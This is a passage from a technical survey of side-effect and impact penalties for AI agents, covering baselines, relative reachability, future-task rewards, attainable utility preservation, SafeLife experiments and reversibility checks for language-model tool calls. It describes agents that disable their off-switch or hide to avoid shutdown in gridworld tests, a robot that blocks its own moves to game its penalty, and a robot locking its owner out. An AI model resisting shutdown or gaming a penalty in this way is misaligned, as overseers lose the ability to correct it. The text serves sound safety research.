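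The inaction baseline is also harder to use in training because it depends on how much time has passed since the start, whereas the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state and the no-op. Vika suggested computing a single penalty at the start by comparing forecasts of what would happen under the agent's policy and under inaction. The commenter Flo asked how this would help, since the penalty would then depend on the agent's complete policy. Vika replied that the designer could pick a random number of steps, run both policies for that long and compare the results, but acknowledged that this needs a complete model of the environment.

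### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong replied to Vika that the stepwise baseline also makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that its current preferences conflict with its future ones. Such an agent may give something up to restrict its own future choices.

In his example, a robot earns r for reaching a blue button. Its penalty is based on its ability to reach a red button, which has an auxiliary reward of p. From n steps away, the red button is worth pγⁿ to a robot that heads straight for it, so moving from n steps away to m steps away costs p|γⁿ − γᵐ|. The robot starts seven steps from the red button and has two routes to the blue one:

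- The short route takes 8 steps. The robot comes within 3 steps of the red button and ends 7 steps away, for a total of rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷).
- The long route takes 46 steps. The robot gets as far as 30 steps from the red button and ends 7 steps away, for a total of rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Suppose the robot can also, without using any time, block itself from moving south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30. The red button lies to the south, so the robot would then need n + 3 turns to reach it. It incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) for this loss of ability. It can then take the short route without further penalty, because no move along the way changes how soon it could reach the red button. With r = 3, p = 1, γ = 0.9 and n = 31, the totals are as follows.

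| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Long route | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.85 |
| Block south, then take the short route | 1.29 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

The robot does best by blocking itself, even though it would not have gone south anyway. The block changes only what the robot *could* have done, which is what the penalty measures. This result depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the robot loses 0.22 by blocking itself and only 0.08 by taking the short route, so it would not block itself.

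Armstrong's reply mentions only the stepwise baseline, but his argument also applies to the other two. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the penalty for a robot m steps away is p|γ⁷ − γᵐ|. When the short route brings the robot within three steps of the button, it could avoid the penalty by making sure it still needed seven turns to reach the button.

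Armstrong traces the problem to deviation measures that depend on what the agent could achieve by its best available actions. A measure that compared only the states themselves, such as whether a vase is whole, would not give the robot this incentive. Something outside the robot could calculate the penalty as if the robot had never restricted itself, but it would have to recognise every such restriction. Treating the block as part of the state makes the robot consistent in a technical sense, but the robot would still choose to enter a state where moving south does nothing.

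### What the agent ought to be doing

In the comments on the same post, the researcher Adam Shimi observed that the baseline is sometimes something that should not happen, as when the car hits the pedestrian, and asked whether the penalty should account for this. Vika replied that a baseline describes what happens by default and filters out effects that the agent did not cause. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Saying what *should* happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

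Shimi then suggested comparing the possible next states with the current state, in which the pedestrian is unhurt. Alexander Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, liked the idea but warned that it would encourage an agent to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting someone turn it off would count as a large loss of ability. He also suggested replacing the no-op with a "dumber" policy trained to represent normal behaviour. Such a policy would at least keep the car on the winding road, but someone would have to decide which behaviour was normal enough to train on.

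Vika's answer works for a measure that only reports a difference. "What would have happened if nobody had deployed this agent?" is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, and nobody has to approve of the result. A penalty also needs an acceptable baseline, because it pushes the agent towards that baseline and doesn't count any harm the baseline already contains. Suppose a robot lifeguard watches a swimmer drown. The robot gets no penalty for the death if the baseline is a no-op, but it does if the baseline is the human lifeguard it replaced, who would have saved the swimmer. A designer who chooses the no-op has decided, perhaps without noticing, that it is acceptable for this robot to stand by.

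Choosing a milder action instead of a no-op still requires judging whether the substitute is safe. Saving a draft is a safe substitute for sending a newsletter, but not for sending a flood warning.

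## Can influence be measured by which states become harder to reach?

Reachability measures depend on what the agent can still do after acting, so they distinguish putting a vase on a shelf from smashing it. The agent can carry the vase back from the shelf but can't reassemble the fragments. An exact comparison of states gives both acts the same score.

### Reachability and unreachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

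R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that the policy π takes to get from x to y. If the agent never arrives, γᴺ counts as 0. Reachability is therefore the value of x to an agent that earns 1 for arriving at y and nothing for anything else. A program can calculate it by working backwards from the target:

R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γ max_a Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y), for x ≠ y.

In the table world, with γ = 0.9, the agent can break a vase on the table (T) in one step, so R(T; B) is 0.9. From the shelf (S), it must first bring the vase back to the table, so R(S; B) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

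| From | To T | To S | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reachability depends on how quickly and how reliably the agent can reach a state. On the thick carpet, where a blow breaks the vase only 60% of the time, the recursion becomes R(T; B) = 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × R(T; B)), which gives about 0.84. With γ set to 1, time has no effect, and reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches the state under the best policy. On the carpet this is 1, because the agent can keep hitting the vase until it breaks.

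The simplest deviation measure based on reachability is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. Safe exploration researchers had already used a version of this to prevent learning robots from getting stuck. With T as the baseline, shelving the vase scores 0.1 and smashing it scores 1.

Since 1 is the maximum, every irreversible act gets the same score, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. This is a serious problem when the task requires an irreversible act. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of making an omelette. Breaking an egg gets the same penalty as setting the kitchen on fire, so once the agent has to break an egg, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the kitchen.

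### Counting every state

Relative reachability looks at all the states the agent might want to reach, instead of only the baseline state. It is the average loss of reachability,

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝒮|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where x runs over the set 𝒮 of all states. The maximum with 0 means that gains in reachability don't cancel losses.

Without discounting, smashing the vase makes two of the three states unreachable, so it scores 2/3. Shelving it scores 0 because every state remains reachable. With γ = 0.9, smashing reduces reachability by 1 for T and 0.9 for S, giving a score of 1.9/3, or about 0.63. Shelving reduces it by 0.1 for T and 0.09 for B, giving a score of 0.19/3, or about 0.06.

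| Act in T | Unreachability, γ = 1 | Unreachability, γ = 0.9 | Relative reachability, γ = 1 | Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Smash | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Nearly half of the discounted score for shelving comes from the extra step the agent would need to break the vase. Relative reachability counts this as a loss like any other, although most owners would be glad that the vase is harder to break.

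The choice of discount matters more if the agent can repair damage. Suppose it could glue the vase together and return it to the table in ten steps. Without discounting, smashing the vase would score 0, even if the agent never repaired it. With γ = 0.9, it would score 0.41. But discounting also reduces the penalty for losing distant options. Naiff and Goel observe that a closely related measure weights the loss of a state by how reachable it is from the baseline. At γ = 0.9, a state fifty steps away can contribute at most 0.005 to the sum, so an agent could make it unreachable with almost no penalty. At γ = 0.99, the maximum is 0.61.

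Discounting accounts for delay but not for other drawbacks of reaching a state. A state one step away counts as easy to reach even if the agent would receive a large negative reward for getting there. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such drawbacks.

They also place relative reachability in a broader class, the value-difference measures:

d(s; s′) = Σ_x w_x f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)).

Here each x is something worth having, V_x(s) is how much of x the agent could get starting from state s, w_x is a weight, and f turns a difference into a penalty. Relative reachability uses states for x, reachability for V_x, equal weights of 1/|𝒮|, and f(d) = max(d, 0). Unreachability also fits this form, with all the weight on the baseline state. Attainable utility uses reward functions for x instead of states.

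### A box in a corner

The Box environment tests whether a penalty can distinguish one irreversible act from another. Krakovna and colleagues used the same kind of learning agent and hidden performance score as in their Sushi and Vase tests. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route requires pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route requires pushing it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither route allows a return to the exact starting state, because even on the longer one, pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it.

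The agent with no penalty put the box in the corner and scored 0. Agents with an unreachability penalty did the same under all three baselines, because they incurred the maximum penalty whichever way they pushed the box. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route and scored close to 1 under all three baselines. Their penalty was larger for pushing the box into the corner, which makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, than for pushing it to the right, which makes far fewer states unreachable.

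Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that being unable to return to the start could be seen as an artefact of this small grid. But she thought the test reflected something real, because irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall may have lost one direction of movement, while a box in a corner has lost them all.

Relative reachability is still much less sensitive to the amount of damage than this result suggests. A room with a hundred vases, each of which can be on its table, on its shelf or broken, has 3¹⁰⁰ possible states. Without discounting, breaking one vase makes two-thirds of these states unreachable, breaking two makes eight-ninths unreachable, and breaking k makes a share of 1 − 3⁻ᵏ unreachable. The first broken vase therefore adds 0.67 to the score and the sixth adds only 0.003, so an agent that has broken five has almost no reason to spare the other 95.

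This happens because each state describes the whole room. Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that a designer can use the reachability of *sets* of states instead. The targets could then be "vase 1 is on its table", "vase 1 is on its shelf" and so on. Each broken vase would make two of the 300 targets unreachable, so a hundred broken vases would score a hundred times as much as one.

### Tasks that nobody has set yet

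Krakovna said on AXRP that relative reachability had originally seemed somewhat ad hoc. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* derives almost the same measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase matters if someone might later ask for flowers in it, but would not if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

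The agent gets an auxiliary reward, on top of its task reward, for being able to carry out possible future tasks:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ_i F(i) V_i*(s).

Each future task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and V_i*(s) is the reachability of its goal from s. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

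Leaving β and D aside, the reward in the table world is the average of a row in the reachability table. The reward is 0.93 in T, 0.90 in S and 0.33 in B, so the agent has a reason not to smash the vase. But the agent also has a reason to shut out a cat that would knock the vase off the table, because the vase's destruction lowers the reward whoever causes it.

To prevent such interference, the designer supplies a baseline policy, such as always doing nothing, and imagines a reference agent that has followed it since the start. Both agents then set out for the same goal from wherever they are. The actual agent earns the reward only when both have arrived, and whichever arrives first has to wait. The value of the future task becomes

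V_i*(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the actual agent and the reference agent need. If the cat has broken the vase in the baseline, the reference agent can never reach a state with a whole vase. The actual agent then earns nothing for being able to reach one, so it has no reason to keep the cat out.

In a deterministic world, the value is the lower of the two reachabilities. With a baseline of T, the averages become 0.93 for doing nothing, 0.87 for shelving and 0.30 for smashing. The averages for shelving and smashing are 0.06 and 0.63 lower than the average for doing nothing, and these differences are their relative reachability scores. The two methods give the agent the same incentives here because the reference agent's reachability doesn't depend on what the actual agent does.

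The paper also formally defines an incentive to interfere. An auxiliary reward creates one if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their filtered reward never creates this incentive in a deterministic world. Waiting for the reference agent can only delay a reward, so no policy can earn more than one that matches the reference agent throughout. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that the definition restricts only which policy is best when there is no task, not how the penalty should rank the others. Krakovna agreed that this matters, because a task reward could make any of those other policies the best one.

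The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop them in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the remaining 90%. If the baseline averages over both possibilities, the vase is whole with probability 0.9. When the person does knock it over, the agent falls 0.9 short of that baseline and is penalized for something it didn't do. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the agent's outcome with what would have happened on that occasion. They don't know how to do this outside a simulation. In a simulation, a designer can reuse the same random seed.

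### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in Sushi, Box and three other small grids. In one of these three, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In another, two boxes block the way to two coins, and in the third, three boxes block the way to three coins. Collecting a coin is irreversible because the coin disappears. For each agent, they used the highest β that still let it complete its task. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects in the other grids.

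| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

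An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start avoided the vase, but it behaved as badly as an agent with no such reward whenever its task required an irreversible step. The exact future-tasks method with a baseline made no mistakes, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. A small neural network that estimated reachability from the current state and a goal state could handle the larger grid, where it reduced side effects by about two-thirds, to roughly one per episode.

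The future tasks are ones the *agent* could carry out, so the method protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. A robot that locks its owner out of a workshop and keeps the key can unlock it at any time, so without discounting the robot has lost none of its options.

### When no state ever comes back

In the real world, no exact state ever recurs, because the air never returns to exactly the same arrangement. A measure of unreachability therefore gives the maximum score to every act that changes anything, whichever baseline it uses.

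Relative reachability works in some worlds of this kind. Suppose we change the table world only by adding a clock that counts from 0 to 100, and the agent acts at the first tick. No state can recur, because the time is part of the state. But an agent that shelves the vase can still reach nearly every later state it could have reached by doing nothing. Without discounting, shelving the vase scores about 0.01 and smashing it about 0.66.

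Chaos is worse because futures that have separated never rejoin. If every movement permanently changes how the air moves, the agent can no longer reach any of the exact states it could have reached by doing nothing, whether it shelves the vase or smashes it. Both acts therefore get the same maximum score. If the designer groups together all states with the vase in the same position, the scores are 0 and 2/3 again.

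On AXRP, Filan raised the problem of air molecules. Krakovna replied that the description of states should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that matter to people. A description that treated all states as the same would be too coarse, because someone might prefer green vases to red ones. Though she had not tried it, she hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features in the higher layers of its neural network, and that designers could then define the measure over those features.

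Grouping doesn't by itself stop trivial states from outweighing important ones. Suppose the room has a dial with 1,000 positions, and the agent can jam it permanently at any of them. The room then has 6,000 states (3 for the vase × 1,000 for the dial's position × 2 for whether the dial is free or jammed). Without discounting, smashing the vase still scores 0.67, but jamming the dial leaves only three states within reach and scores 0.9995. If the designer records only whether the dial is jammed, not its position, the score for jamming it drops to 0.5. Smashing the vase now scores higher, but by much less than most people would want.

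Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a good description of states might make separate weights unnecessary, but she wasn't sure. The dial example suggests that both a good description and separate weights would help.

### Making it affordable

The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of states, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes. The table world has nine pairs of states, but a room with twenty such vases has about 3.5 billion states and 12 billion billion pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, concluded that relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. Krakovna and colleagues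 proposed using a set of representative states and training the agent to reach each of them.

Some recent work needs a smaller table because it estimates how reversible each action is. The agent in *Learning to Undo* (2025) receives r − λ(1 − Φ), where r is its reward, Φ is an estimate of how reversible its action is in the present state, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This takes one entry for each state and action instead of one for each pair of states. But the table still becomes unmanageable in a large world, and every completely irreversible action gets the same penalty, λ.

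Language-model agents change files, bookings and accounts by calling software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces work on avoiding irreversible actions from relative reachability to these agents, and notes that researchers have mostly tested for risky actions during evaluations. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each call before the agent makes it. A person writes down how to undo each tool's effects. The program then looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed call and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a reversal that incurs a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.8.

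Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, while the two strongest did worse there and fell by more than 0.2 on the retail tasks. The rewards do not directly measure how much harm the program prevented. Scoring a plan by its weakest step also brings back the problem with unreachability, since a plan with one irreversible deletion and a plan with a hundred both score 0.

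*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for a registry that sorts 536 tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the previous state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the registry, partly because of different assumptions about who might observe a change.

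Whether an action is exactly reversible also depends on what the description of the state includes. In tests of Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files, the state included the files' contents and any unfinished merge, but not Git's own log of past moves. With the unfinished merge included, the standard way to undo a commit did not always restore the state. If the state had also included the log, almost no undo would have counted as exact, because Git records the undo there too.

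Restoring an earlier state can itself do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then added a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the new paragraph. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the paragraph, so the file did not return to its original state. Being able to reach an old state therefore doesn't show that an agent can repair the harm it has done.

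## Can influence be measured by how well many goals could still be served?

Relative reachability counts the states an agent can still reach, whether or not anyone would want to be in them. Alexander Turner proposed instead measuring an act's influence by how much it changes an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues start from everyday trade-offs. Someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, and breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases.

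A designer writes a reward function, watches the agent make mistakes, and then writes a better one. The new reward function fixes the problem if a factory robot has gone to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot has broken an expensive machine. Nobody knows in advance which reward function will be correct, so Turner and colleagues want the agent to stay able to serve many different ones. They call this method attainable utility preservation (AUP).

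### The penalty

The attainable utility of a state is the value an agent could obtain from there if it pursued a given reward function optimally. The designer supplies a set ℛ of auxiliary rewards, which the agent uses only to measure influence. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_{Rᵢ ∈ ℛ} |Q_{Rᵢ}(s, a) − Q_{Rᵢ}(s, ∅)|.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the agent's total ability to serve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing,

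SCALE(s) = Σ_{Rᵢ ∈ ℛ} Q_{Rᵢ}(s, ∅),

and the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how wrong the designer thinks R might be.

Krakovna and colleagues use a version that averages the changes instead of scaling them. In the table world, suppose γ is 0.9 and each state has its own auxiliary reward, which is 1 when the agent first reaches that state. The attainable utilities then equal the reachabilities.

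| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After shelving | After smashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase on the shelf | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Relative reachability gave shelving a score of 0.06 and smashing 0.63. The scores here are slightly higher because the average includes gains. For example, smashing the vase makes the goal of having a broken vase easier to achieve.

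Turner and colleagues' version divides by the total after doing nothing, which is 2.8, so shelving scores 0.29/2.8, or 0.10, and smashing scores 2/2.8, or 0.71. If the agent that only wants the table clear earns 1 for clearing it, and λ is 0.67, it nets 0.93 by shelving the vase and 0.52 by smashing it. Optimisation power gave these two acts the same score.

After dividing by SCALE, multiplying every auxiliary reward by 1,000 no longer changes the score, but adding a constant does. If each auxiliary reward were 1 higher at every step, every value would rise by 10 and the differences would stay the same, yet the score for smashing would fall from 0.71 to 0.06. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem. With shelving as the mild action, smashing scores 6.9 whatever constant the designer adds.

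### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable of serving goals, as well as less, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to serve any goal. Compared with that, hiding is a gain for almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Penalizing all changes gives hiding a very large penalty. It also discourages the agent from switching itself off unasked, because that would be a loss.

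Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables an off-switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility, while agents also penalized for gains did not. With the starting-state baseline, every penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch, probably because disabling it was irreversible. They had no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world. The pattern disappeared in a different test, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues, so the protection depends partly on how a simulation represents being switched off.

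Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every difference can discourage welcome changes. Suppose the vase in the table world is already broken, and the agent has one last chance to glue it together. Repairing it changes the three attainable utilities by 1, 0.9 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.67, the same as for smashing an intact vase. If only losses were penalized, the penalty for the repair would be 0.03. The designer could offer a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty, but only for improvements they had thought of.

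### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues compared versions of the penalty in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- In Options, the agent should move a crate out of its way without wedging it in a corner.
- In Damage, it should get past a pacing human without bumping into them.
- In Correction, it should leave its off-switch alone, although the episode will then end before it reaches its goal.
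- In Offset, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
- In Interference, it should not block a pallet that is on its way to a human.

The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and its hidden performance score fell by 2 if it caused the side effect. By default there were 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning every state a random value between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. The "model-free" agent learned by trial and error for 6,000 episodes, and Turner and colleagues averaged its performance over 50 trials. Most of the other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and used inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues changed one design choice at a time to find out which ones mattered.

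| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
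| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In Correction, the version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, which supports penalizing gains too. The model-free agent failed because, without rollouts, it was hardly penalized for disabling the switch.

The table makes relative reachability look worse than it is. Turner and colleagues tested it with an inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, and they expect that it would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses. The experiment therefore supports those two choices, but it doesn't show that measuring influence by goals is better than measuring it by states. Their main practical argument for goals is that AUP needs less computation, since it uses only one Q-function for each auxiliary reward instead of a value for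 every pair of states.

The agent's behavior also depended on λ, the weight of the penalty. It began to cause side effects when λ was small, and it never ended an episode by reaching its goal when λ was above 1. An agent can't earn auxiliary reward after an episode ends, so finishing removes all its attainable utility and the penalty equals SCALE. The agent then gets 1 − λ for finishing, which is negative when λ is above 1. The model-free agent left its off-switch alone only at these values of λ, when it had no reason to reach the goal anyway. A designer who wanted more caution would have to exempt the end of a successful task from the penalty.

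The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary rewards were enough. If the ability to serve one goal were unrelated to the ability to serve another, a designer would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to serve different goals rise and fall together.

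### SafeLife

These gridworlds had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes an attempt to scale the method up to SafeLife, a game with billions of states that *SafeLife 1.0* had introduced six months earlier. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. It can also ruin fragile green patterns, sometimes just by coming near them, but this doesn't affect its reward.

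The researchers scored side effects by using the earth mover's distance to compare where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. The agent never received this score.

Random rewards for every possible view of the game would have taken far too much experience to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train a network that compressed each view into one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how to obtain this reward, and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

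The researchers compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, and with one penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward, relative to no penalty | Penalty on distance from the start, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
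| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

The simpler penalty did well on side effects in the three tasks where little changed unless the agent changed it, because keeping every cell as it was at the start is almost the same there as leaving the green cells alone. It failed where the world changed on its own, which is where AUP had its clearest success.

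The researchers tested the agents in the same small sets of environments used for training. They also ran a separate test on the easy building task, with a new environment in every episode. Side effects increased in that test, but the AUP agent still caused fewer than the agent with no penalty.

Two results are hard to explain. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although adding more had helped in the gridworlds. The penalized agents also learned some tasks faster than the unpenalized one, and the researchers suspected that the penalty was acting as a hint about the task. If so, some of the improvement in reward did not come from preserving the ability to pursue other goals. The agent's behavior was again sensitive to λ. It became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

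### What followed

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recast the problem as a game in which a human reveals the AI's objective only after the AI has started acting. Until then, the AI does best by maintaining its expected performance across all the plausible objectives. This gives a clearer reason for preserving options than the original penalty did. But in this game the AI benefits from becoming better able to serve those objectives, whereas AUP penalizes such gains.

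Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the penalty to agents that are unsure what state the world is in. The penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, below deferring to humans, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth, and above the task itself. For each auxiliary utility, Nayebi compares the expected score under the agent's beliefs before and after it acts, where the score rates the state itself, not what the agent could achieve from it. With one utility for each state of the table world, shelving and smashing would both get a penalty of 0.67. The auxiliary utilities therefore have to describe what remains possible, as in Nayebi's example of whether the off-switch still works. Nayebi reports that measures of this kind work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but that agents that use tools for hours will need richer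 training data.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the sum of differences from a cautious default but replaces the Q-functions with scores from overseers, such as weaker AI models. One reason is that optimal Q-functions are hard to compute.

Other recent work on language-model agents penalizes specific faults instead of general changes in ability. The agents in *RLVP* (2026) lose reward for breaking rules such as "read before you change anything". With this penalty, a small model took about a sixth as many harmful actions on one benchmark, and its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, though it still rarely solved the tasks. Unlike a heavy AUP penalty in SafeLife, the penalty didn't make the agent passive, but it required someone to write the rules.

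### Do random goals stand in for human ones?

Turner states the hope behind AUP directly: an agent that stays able to pursue random goals should also stay able to pursue the correct one. For acts that the agent can quickly reverse, this is provable. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* includes a proof that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other, for certain and within k steps, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between them by more than

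(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

For the table and the shelf, k is 1 and the limit is 1, out of a maximum value of 10. The limit applies to every such goal, including the correct one, even if nobody knows which goal is correct.

There is no similar guarantee for irreversible acts, and a measure based on random goals can fail to detect them almost entirely. Suppose an agent hardly discounts the future and can travel to any of N states and stay there. If its goal assigns each state a random reward between 0 and 1, it will go to the state with the highest reward, which is N/(N + 1) on average. In the table world, the agent can choose among three states while the vase is whole and only one after smashing it, so its expected reward per step falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Now add a dial with 1,000 positions that the agent can turn freely. Smashing the vase then reduces the number of available states from 3,000 to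 1,000, but the expected reward falls by only 0.0007. The drop is so small because, for nearly every random goal, some dial position with the vase broken gives almost as much reward as the best state with the vase whole.

An owner who wants a whole vase loses everything in both cases. Drawing more random goals would not help, because 0.0007 is already the average over all of them. Relative reachability would still give the smash 0.67, because it measures the reachability of each state separately. So AUP with purely random goals becomes useless for measuring this kind of damage as the world grows. It should work better for things needed for almost every goal, such as energy, time and freedom from shutdown.

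The experiments are consistent with this. In a gridworld with a few dozen states, one crate in a corner makes a large share of them unreachable. In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward that worked best was a learned summary of what the agent saw. A random weighting of the image, which is closer to a random goal, cut side effects by 48% in the task where new cells appeared at random, but only slightly in the other three.

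Turner and colleagues suggest a remedy for agents that see only part of their world. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use what it had learned as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The designer would then not need to list forbidden acts, because the agent would incur a penalty for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or equipment. This seems much more promising than using random goals, but it makes choosing the auxiliary goals a judgment about what matters, like choosing the variables or weights in the other measures.

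### Whose ability?

Like the future-tasks reward, AUP protects the *agent's* own abilities as a proxy for people's abilities, which are much harder to calculate. This proxy is reasonable when both depend on the same things. For example, a fire in the workshop leaves both the robot and its owner less able to make anything.

Measuring the robot's attainable utilities instead of the owner's fails when an act affects the two differently. Suppose the owner of the vase can't reach the shelf, and the robot will not fetch things down. Before the robot shelves the vase, the owner can leave it on the table or smash it, but can't shelve it. Afterwards, the owner can only leave it on the shelf. The owner's three attainable utilities change by 1, 1 and 0.9, an average of 0.97. For the robot, the same act scores 0.10. The measure can also penalize an act that benefits the owner, such as when a robot loses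 ability by handing the owner its only key.

Penalizing gains covers some of these cases, because an agent that takes control away from people often becomes more able itself. It doesn't cover an agent that could already do everything and merely stops others from doing the same, or one that leaves the work to a subagent while its own abilities stay constant. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* first rules out actions that exceed a limit on harm to the recipient of care, then uses another objective to choose among the rest. Measures of human power go further and calculate what people can attain.

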